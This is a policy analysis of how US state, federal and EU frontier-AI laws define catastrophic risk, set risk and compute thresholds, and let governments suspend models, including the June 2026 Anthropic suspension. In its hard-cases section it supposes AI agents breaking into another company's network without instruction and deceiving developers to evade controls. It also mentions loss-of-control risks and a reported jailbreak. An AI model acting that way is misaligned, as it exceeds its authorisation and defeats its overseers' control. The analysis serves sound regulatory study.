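| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Same as SB 53, with cyber weapons added and a different test for weapons help |

SB 1047 was the broadest of these. Its last category covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which made the list open-ended. Its $500 million threshold applied to cyberattacks and crimes, while its weapons category covered only mass casualties. No later version has kept the open-ended category.

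The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than a dozen changes made to SB 53 between July and September 2025 and attributes them to opponents' concerns. Most of them narrowed the bill. It stopped covering help with a cyberattack and kept only attacks a model carries out itself. It also replaced "limited" human intervention with no meaningful oversight and removed the reference to a scheme or course of conduct. The main change that broadened the bill lowered the required number of victims from 100 to 50. This may have been part of a bargain in which the bill's supporters accepted narrower rules on how the harm must occur in exchange for the lower number.

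Legislators seem never to have published a reason for choosing 50 deaths rather than 100, or $1 billion rather than $500 million. The two limits are roughly consistent. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so preventing 50 deaths is worth about $650 million and preventing 100 is worth about $1.3 billion. Nothing suggests that legislators derived the limits this way, and they probably chose round numbers that sounded serious.

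After September 2025, lawmakers copied the figures from one law to another. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act with a memorandum objecting that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law. Although her objection was to vagueness, the amendments also adopted California's lower casualty figure along with the rest of its text.

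Some accounts still give New York's outdated figure of 100 people, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), which confirms that Illinois uses California's figures. The figure in the New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) is "more than fifty".

A lower threshold does not always make a law stricter. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), uses a similar definition to protect developers. It would free them from liability for harms to 100 or more people, or of at least $1 billion, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Lowering the threshold to 50 people would protect developers in more cases.

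### What the definition leaves out on purpose

SB 53 excludes four kinds of harm even when they meet the numerical thresholds and fit a covered pathway. SB 1047 contained versions of two of these exclusions. The other two, on federal activity and share prices, were among the late changes to SB 53.

The first exclusion is for information that anyone could already find in a substantially similar form. If a model repeats a recipe from a public chemistry manual, any deaths that follow do not count. The source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot argue in its defense that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. "Substantially similar" is hard to define. The steps for making a pathogen might all be public but scattered across forty papers, with no ordered and corrected set of instructions available. By the committee's reasoning about search engines, assembling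 those steps is the new danger, so the exclusion should not cover it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses this idea twice. It keeps the exclusion and, in the weapons pathway, replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available". Basic advice would then count if nobody could get it elsewhere, while expert tutoring might not count if a developer could show that the same guidance was already public. The bill also adds cyber weapons, which is a clearer expansion because it covers a model that helps a person attack computers, which the state laws leave out.

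The statute also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A frontier model that helped the US military plan a lawful strike would pose no catastrophic risk under the statute, however many people the strike killed. The exclusion does not cover foreign governments or unlawful federal conduct.

The third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, a hacker might build an attack tool from ten programs and use a frontier model only to translate the menus. Since the main definition already requires a material contribution, this exclusion adds little except certainty for developers whose models are built into other companies' products.

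A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage under SB 53, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) or the FRONTIER Act. New York's amended law also has a section on the subject. Without this exclusion, a fall in share prices could exceed the $1 billion limit even if nobody had been hurt or robbed. Nvidia, for example, lost nearly $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, when a new model from DeepSeek alarmed investors.

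### The European Union's open-ended definition

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and those effects must be able to spread at scale. The Act sets no casualty or dollar threshold and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Its introductory text gives examples that no American frontier law covers, including harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

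Developers needed something more specific to work with. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks that its signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
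- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

The first three European risks closely resemble the American pathways. Manipulation is the main addition, and it rarely occurs as a single incident. The European cyberattack category is also broader, because it includes attacks that a model helps people carry out as well as those it carries out alone.

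Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. Developers do this search themselves and have an interest in finding little, so some may search seriously while others submit boilerplate. In practice, the EU's coverage may therefore be closer to the four named risks than to the Act's broad definition.

The two systems differ most clearly in what developers have to report after something goes wrong. A developer of a systemic-risk model in the EU must report serious incidents, and an incident can count as serious if it causes one death.

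### Five hard cases

The table applies SB 53 to five events. The Binance theft is real. The others are hypothetical, with figures chosen to test the limits.

| Event | Harm large enough? | Single incident? | Listed pathway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoner uses a model's advice and kills 40 people | Not unless at least 11 more are seriously injured | Yes | Only if the poison is a chemical weapon and the help was expert-level |
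| Sixty users of one chatbot die by suicide over a year | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hackers steal $6.3 billion from Binance | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| AI agents break into another company and cause $200,000 in losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI gradually causes mass unemployment or concentrates power | Probably not | No | No |

The poisoning killed 40 people in one building, which is below the threshold, but the developer may still have faced a catastrophic risk. The definition depends on what could foreseeably happen, and the same advice could have killed 60 people in a larger building. A developer that learned of the case would have good reason to revise its risk assessment.

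It is much less clear whether the company would have to report the poisoning. SB 53 requires companies to report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", but a company could argue that a risk of more than 50 deaths has not materialized when 40 people die.

The pathway depends on what counts as a chemical weapon, a term SB 53 does not define. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the federal chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and given her a minor burn. A poisoning that killed 40 people would be much more likely to count as a chemical weapons attack. But if the poisoner had only asked which common pesticide is deadliest, the developer could invoke the exclusion for public information.

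The sixty suicides are enough to meet the death threshold, but they occur in different places over twelve months and do not look like a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the incident was the release of a defective model. That argument would have been easier under the July draft, which used the phrase "course of conduct".

The pathway requirement is a bigger obstacle. Encouraging a suicide is a felony in California, but it is a separate crime from murder and assault, the only crimes of violence SB 53 lists. The chatbot also has not evaded anyone's control if it was talking to users much as its training had led it to.

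The first version of New York's law had no single-incident rule, and it covered any crime in the state's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Intentionally aiding a suicide is such a crime, so 100 such deaths might have qualified, although the company could have argued that each user was an intervening human actor. The amendments halved the number of victims required but made it much harder to count people who die in separate incidents.

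Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea. After investigating, Binance said the hackers had prepared for months, in steps that included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. The loss is more than six times the limit, and cryptocurrency is very likely intangible property.

The definition still probably does not cover the theft. People planned and directed it, so it is hard to describe as conduct with no meaningful human oversight. There is a better case for the third pathway, evading control, because a hijacked tool is no longer under its owner's control. But "evading" suggests an act by the model, and this tool seems to have followed the wrong people's instructions. If a court treated the hackers as the tool's users, the tool would not have evaded control.

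The tool would also have to run on a frontier model, and the model would have to have contributed materially. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. One essential step could still be a material contribution. The July draft of SB 53, which included assisting a cyberattack, would have fit better, and the FRONTIER Act's cyber-weapon clause might too.

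Suppose that AI agents working on a routine task break into another company's network without being instructed to, and the cleanup costs $200,000. The conduct is exactly what the second pathway describes, but the damage is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion limit. This is the reverse of the Binance case.

Such an event is a useful warning, so it matters whether anyone has to report it. Under SB 53, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer would have to report this break-in only if the agents had also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill's July draft would also have required reporting a loss of control that caused financial loss or property damage.

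The first version of New York's law would have required a report within 72 hours if the agents had acted on their own and the episode gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if it injured no one. The act does not define loss of control, so regulators might receive many trivial reports, but that drawback is small compared with the benefit of hearing about serious incidents early.

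**Unemployment and concentration of power.** Gradual economic change fails every part of the definition. Lost wages are probably not lost property, there is no identifiable incident, and no pathway fits. The definition would also miss many sudden seizures of power. If officials or executives used frontier models to take over a government and kept control of the models throughout, the second and third pathways would not apply, and the first would apply only if they used a weapon of mass destruction.

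### Sudden harm and cumulative harm

Supporters of a short list can fairly claim that developers know what to do under it, because a company can test its models for the listed dangers. Hochul made a similar point when she complained about specificity.

The list is less clear than its numbers make it seem. In the cases above, deaths or dollars were usually easy to count. It was harder to define what makes oversight meaningful, where an incident ends, and when help is expert-level. No court appears to have interpreted any of these terms yet.

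The argument from evidence is weaker than it looks. The advisers who wrote the report behind SB 53 wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treated the three pathways as clear examples of it. But in the same analysis, the committee said that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job displacement have already had real-world effects. It described loss of control and mass harm by malicious users as debated and less established.

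A better defense is based on how quickly harm develops. The committee quotes the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma that acting early may waste effort, but waiting for proof may leave a society unprepared. Waiting is most dangerous when the harm is sudden and irreversible, as with an engineered pandemic. When harm builds slowly, governments can measure it and respond. This argument is persuasive for unemployment, which statistical agencies track every month, but less so for concentration of power, because a company or faction with enough power can prevent the response.

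The most practical reason for the short list may be that it is easier to agree on politically. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, whose definition was open-ended. He signed the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic supported, although several industry groups still opposed it. Two more states then adopted SB 53's definition, and a Republican and a Democrat put nearly the same text into a federal bill.

The definition only partly explains this success. SB 1047 also imposed much heavier duties, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and Newsom's veto message objected to its focus on the largest models rather than to its list of harms. Politicians may also readily accept a definition that will rarely apply.

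Critics of the short list can argue that deaths matter no less when they are spread out. If a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to one death for every ten million of them, it will contribute to 100 deaths. The law does not count those deaths as part of a catastrophe, though it does count a single attack that kills 51 people as one.

One reply is that other laws deal with such deaths. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Families can also sue. A law written for one product can address it much more precisely than a general definition of catastrophe could.

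Another reply is that adding up scattered deaths would make the limit meaningless. Any product with a billion users will have some connection to 51 deaths in a year, just as cars and painkillers do. Every popular model would then count as a catastrophic risk, and developers would have no reason to treat a bioweapon differently from bad medical advice.

This is a good argument against counting every death, but there are options in between. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would let regulators count a series of similar attacks together without including unrelated accidents. A duty to report patterns of serious injury, closer to the EU's approach, would produce evidence about cumulative harm without labeling it a catastrophe. Neither change would do much about concentration of power, which isn't measured in casualties.

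## How much risk is acceptable, and when a government may step in

The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how bad an event must be, while a risk threshold limits how likely it may be. For example, a government might require the yearly chance of a model helping to kill 50 people to stay below 1 in 1,000. SB 53 and the laws that copy it contain no such number, so two developers could estimate the same chance and disagree about whether it counts as "material".

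### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two ways of deciding that a model is too dangerous. A capability threshold is an ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. The paper's example of a risk threshold is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

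Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because people care about being harmed, not about test scores, but they are much harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, use that figure to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for everyday decisions. If risk estimates improve, the risk thresholds should play a more direct part.

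Suppose a company decides that its model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 50 people. It estimates that ten groups a year would try to use the model for this, so the model can add no more than about 1 in 10,000 to each group's chance of success. The company then asks its chemists how much help would make that difference, and sets the capability threshold at that level. Because this method makes the assumptions visible, an outsider can point out that the threshold is ten times too loose if the true number of groups is a hundred.

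Later proposals add a third element, a minimum standard for safeguards. Once a model reaches a given capability, its safeguards must keep the risk below the chosen limit. A more capable model needs stronger safeguards to stay below the same limit.

Developers still usually express acceptable risk as capability thresholds, without stating a likelihood or severity of harm, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and every company scored below 25%. One framework that scored 4% refers to reducing risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The assessment recommends that companies state a maximum probability for each level of severity, because they already accept some level of risk whether or not they write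 it down.

Many developers also measure only marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the risk from models that rivals have already released, it rises with every release, so successive models could each add a little risk and still pass.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should explore risk thresholds too, because regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues similarly from food and drug safety, where manufacturers are not the only judges of their own products.

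### Limits in other industries

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's interest. HSE had already proposed the figure for workers in a document about nuclear power stations, and Britain's current nuclear regulator, the ONR, links its own decisions to the same framework. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark for the reactor itself of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of operation.

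HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000. This is the nearest existing equivalent to a risk threshold for SB 53's catastrophes, although SB 53 also counts serious injuries. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of major chemical sites, described HSE's limit as the only criterion of its kind that the UK had adopted.

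The 1 in 5,000 figure came from a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Officials had studied the installations, and Parliament discussed the results. After improvements to the site, ministers decided that the remaining risk was just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that level of risk, and warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

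In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) calls for designs in which catastrophic failures are "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the overall limit is divided equally among them.

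These limits work because regulators have data to compare them with. HSE could report that in 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction, far below HSE's limit, and 1 in 388,565 in service industries. Aircraft makers can test parts and count failures over tens of millions of flight hours a year. The FAA's newer circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to calculate the average probability per flight hour and how to justify the data used.

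Nuclear power is a more useful comparison for AI, because core damage is too rare to measure well by counting accidents. Engineers instead study the pumps, valves and power supplies, which fail often enough to count, and calculate the chance that enough of them will fail together to damage the core. AI has no equivalent list of parts with known failure rates. Developers replace their models every few months, and many of the feared events involve an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The Delphi panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe are among the best available, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With uncertainty that large, an inspector could not tell a model that meets a 1 in 5,000 limit from one that exceeds it several times over.

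A number could still be useful as a statement of how much risk society will accept. HSE describes its own criteria as guidelines to be interpreted "with commonsense", and Canvey Island shows that a government can decide what risk is acceptable in one case and apply that decision to others. But it would be a mistake to write such a number into law and expect a court to enforce it like a speed limit.

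### How small risks add up

A risk limit that applies to each model separately does not cap the total risk from all models. If each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 50 people, and the risks are independent, 30 such models have about a 3% chance of causing at least one event in a year and about a 26% chance over ten years. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 a year (30 × 50 ÷ 1,000).

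If all 30 models instead met HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, the combined yearly chance would be about 0.6%, with 0.3 expected deaths. To keep the group at 1 in 5,000, a regulator would have to hold each model to about 1 in 150,000.

The assumption of independence is reasonable for accidents that start inside a model, such as a model escaping its developer's control, though models trained in similar ways may also fail in similar ways. It is much less reasonable for misuse. If ten groups want to make a nerve agent, having 30 models to choose from does not increase the number of groups, so the thirtieth model adds much less danger than the first, unless its safeguards are the weakest.

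The expected toll of 1.5 deaths a year, which seems too small to justify a special law, assumes that every catastrophe kills 50 people. Fifty deaths is the minimum for a catastrophe, and some would be far worse. If one in ten of these events killed 10,000 people instead of 50, the expected toll would be about 31 deaths a year. Most of the expected harm would then come from the worst and least likely events, which are also the hardest to estimate.

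### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer has reduced risk enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Act sets no numerical limit on risk. Licensed outside verifiers would apply the test to the largest developers and report at least every six months.

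Failing the test would not automatically keep a model off the market. The verifier would recommend corrections, the developer would have to describe its response, and a redacted version of the report would become public. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory. The penalties in this part of the bill apply to conduct such as not hiring a verifier, refusing it access or misleading the government.

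The bill does not explain how to compare benefits with deaths. One way is to use the Department of Transportation's $13 million per death again, which values 50 deaths at $650 million and a million deaths at $13 trillion. The table shows how much risk the test would then allow if each event were the model's only catastrophic risk.

| Model's yearly benefit | Highest acceptable yearly chance of 50 deaths | Highest acceptable yearly chance of a million deaths |
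|---|---|---|
| $65 million | 10% | 1 in 200,000 |
| $650 million | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| $130 billion | No limit: the benefit would cover 200 such events a year | 1% |

A more useful model is therefore allowed to be more dangerous. If a model were worth $130 billion a year, its benefits would roughly equal its expected harm even with a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people. The wording does not rule out approving such a model, though a verifier is unlikely to do so openly.

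There is still a good case for weighing benefits. Suppose a medical model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year but has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an event that kills 50. On average, such events would kill one person every 20 years. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 would block the model, and far more people would die. Drug regulators already weigh benefits this way when they accept side effects in a cancer treatment that they would not accept in a headache pill.

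One argument for an absolute limit is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. A patient who takes a cancer drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, but people killed in a chemical attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker, and the profits went to somebody else. HSE also objects that tests based on costs and benefits "do not impose an upper bound on risk", although society regards some risks as unacceptable however unlikely they are.

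Benefits are also easy to overstate. The developer knows the most about them and has an incentive to be optimistic. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those beyond what existing models provide. The difference could be very large, because a customer who loses access to one model can often switch to another that is nearly as good.

The test also lets a very useful model pass without cheap safeguards, because it compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 50-death event from 2% to 1%. By the same valuation, it prevents $6.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a model with $1 billion in benefits would pass the test without it.

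British safety law requires operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Withdrawn guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) mentions a suggestion that, for the highest tolerable risks, a measure might have to cost ten times its benefit before an operator could refuse it. HSE treats risks above that level as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases.

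The same structure would suit AI better than the FRONTIER Act's test alone. A limit on the worst risks would protect bystanders, and developers would have to take every precaution worth its cost against risks below that limit. Uncertain probabilities would make the limit hard to enforce. But they are no reason to prefer the benefit test, which requires the same probabilities and also a forecast of the benefits.

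### Europe's developer-written limits

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to set their own limits in advance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories commit to clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. They must also explain how those thresholds guide their decisions. A developer may express the limits as levels of capability, without stating a probability of harm. It should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

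Setting a separate limit for each risk is an advantage over the American bill, because a developer that offsets a high risk of a cyberattack with a model's usefulness in law or medicine must at least say so. The weakness is that each company writes its own limits. One could accept ten times as much risk as another, and a reader might not notice if both expressed their limits as capability levels. Under the FRONTIER Act, every verifier at least has to answer the same question.

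### Emergency orders and Anthropic's alternative

An intervention threshold is the level of danger at which a government may stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce power over a model's development and internal use as well as its release. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to show adequate evidence for the order at the hearing, but an officer chosen by the Secretary could preside.

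A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes.

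Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

The standard for an order is also looser than "imminent" suggests. The catastrophic risk need only be "present or impending", and any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough harm counts as a catastrophic risk. Read literally, the standard covers a present risk of a distant harm, such as that posed by a model that might plausibly help with an attack in five years. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring the harm itself to be near.

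The Secretary can also issue an emergency order without applying the benefit test, so a model could be suspended even after passing its verifier's assessment. A model that failed the assessment could stay on the market if its risk was not imminent.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill circulated in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the usual figures. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model, and that no other agency could suspend it. Evaluators would have the same 72 hours to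 report a danger.

Both bills appear below beside a suspension that actually happened in June 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce Department |
| Danger required | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar size | National security concern, with no stated level of harm |
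| Pathways | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes without human oversight; evading control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | None |
| Court's role | Review after a final order | Approval before any suspension | No approval beforehand |

Requiring a judge's approval is the best feature of Anthropic's draft. A judge has less reason than a Secretary of Commerce to favor or punish a particular company. Approval can also be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, though either official would struggle to assess technical and perhaps classified evidence that fast.

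The short list of pathways is harder to defend. If a model were guiding people through making a nerve agent, the government apparently could not use this power, because a nerve agent is a chemical weapon, not a biological one. The draft's ban on other agencies would make this gap worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He is clearly right about the list of pathways, though Anthropic's version protects better against misuse of the power.

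### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

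The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

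The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked by asking Fable 5 to read software and fix its flaws. The company said a demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company with a lot of money at stake, and the government may have had stronger evidence that it chose not to share.

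If Anthropic's description is accurate, the evidence fell far short of a catastrophe threshold, because a handful of minor, known software flaws does not amount to a material risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models from being released. It also said that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This marginal-risk argument shows that Fable 5 is acceptably safe only if those other models are.

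Anthropic and its defenders objected to the process, not to the government having the power to block a model. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted that the company had called for the government to have that power two days earlier. The order followed a dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had told federal agencies to stop working with the company. In MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said such decisions need protection from "impulse and political favoritism". The dispute does not show that the order was retaliation, but without a published finding, outsiders could not tell whether it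 was.

A power without a fixed threshold has some merit. Intelligence agencies may learn of a danger that they cannot describe in public, and a government may reasonably want to act against a serious cyberattack that would cause only $200 million in damage. These concerns could justify a short suspension, but they don't explain why the government could not give the company a classified explanation or put the evidence before a judge.

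The FRONTIER Act might not prevent another order like the one in June. Under the act, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by using the act's emergency orders. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners, could argue that this rule did not apply. Anthropic's draft, as CNA describes it, bars other agencies from suspending models, whatever their reason, and requires the Commerce Department to go to court, so it would probably have stopped the June order. Congress could add that protection to the FRONTIER Act while keeping the act's longer list of dangers.

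## Compute thresholds: how the 10^25 and 10^26 limits work

A government must decide which models to examine before it can assess their risk. Most governments that have set a limit for this purpose base it on training compute. The limit is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in South Korea and the three American states with frontier AI laws.

### Estimating a model's training compute

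For most large language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

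Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI arrives at the same figure, which is almost four times the EU limit and a little over a third of the American one.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts" that use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU limit. Counting all 671 billion parameters would wrongly give 6 × 10^25, six times the limit.

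Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware use. Under the method in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. In one example, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

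The EU accepts either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model slightly above 10^25.

Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute, because many companies publish neither parameter counts nor the amount of training data. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the public could not tell whether the model exceeded the American limit of 10^26.

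### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defense of compute limits. Its main argument rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models' prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute increases. Models with lower error have usually had broader and stronger abilities, which make them more useful to an attacker and more damaging if they fail.

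Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator can ask for strong security from the start. Without it, thieves could steal a model before anyone has tested it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly argues that governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it.

A developer also cannot easily avoid the limit, because with a given training method, using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Benchmark scores and parameter counts are easier to manipulate. Data-center operators can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data, so regulators can check the developer's own figure.

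Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, not counting staff or earlier experiments. They call their assumed rental price optimistic, so real costs were probably higher. Belfield expected regulation of the largest training runs to involve only five to ten companies.

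Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, with a model's safeguards then based on later tests and a risk assessment. The EU already regulates online platforms this way, requiring risk assessments from those with at least 45 million monthly users. Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a system, and a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one.

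### Where the two numbers came from

Neither limit is based on a published finding that models become dangerous at that level. Executive Order 14110 defined the models it addressed in two ways. It described them as models with tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing serious security risks, and it also set a placeholder threshold of 10^26. The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26 over another number.

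The best clue to the reasoning behind the limits is their position relative to existing models. Heim and Koessler distinguish limits above, at and below the frontier. They place the American limit of 10^26 above it, because no developer had officially reported a 10^26 model by July 2024. The reasoning would be that nobody can predict the abilities of unprecedented models. Belfield described 10^26 as an emerging standard that its supporters meant to raise over time, so that it would still cover only a few systems.

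The EU set its limit of 10^25 FLOP close to the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the limit. The limit fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The Commission explained a third threshold in enough detail for readers to check its reasoning and disagree with it, which is not possible for 10^25 or 10^26. Its guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training used more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. To support that figure, the Commission calculated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It changed the threshold after a public consultation because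 several of its earlier examples were research models that nobody sold.

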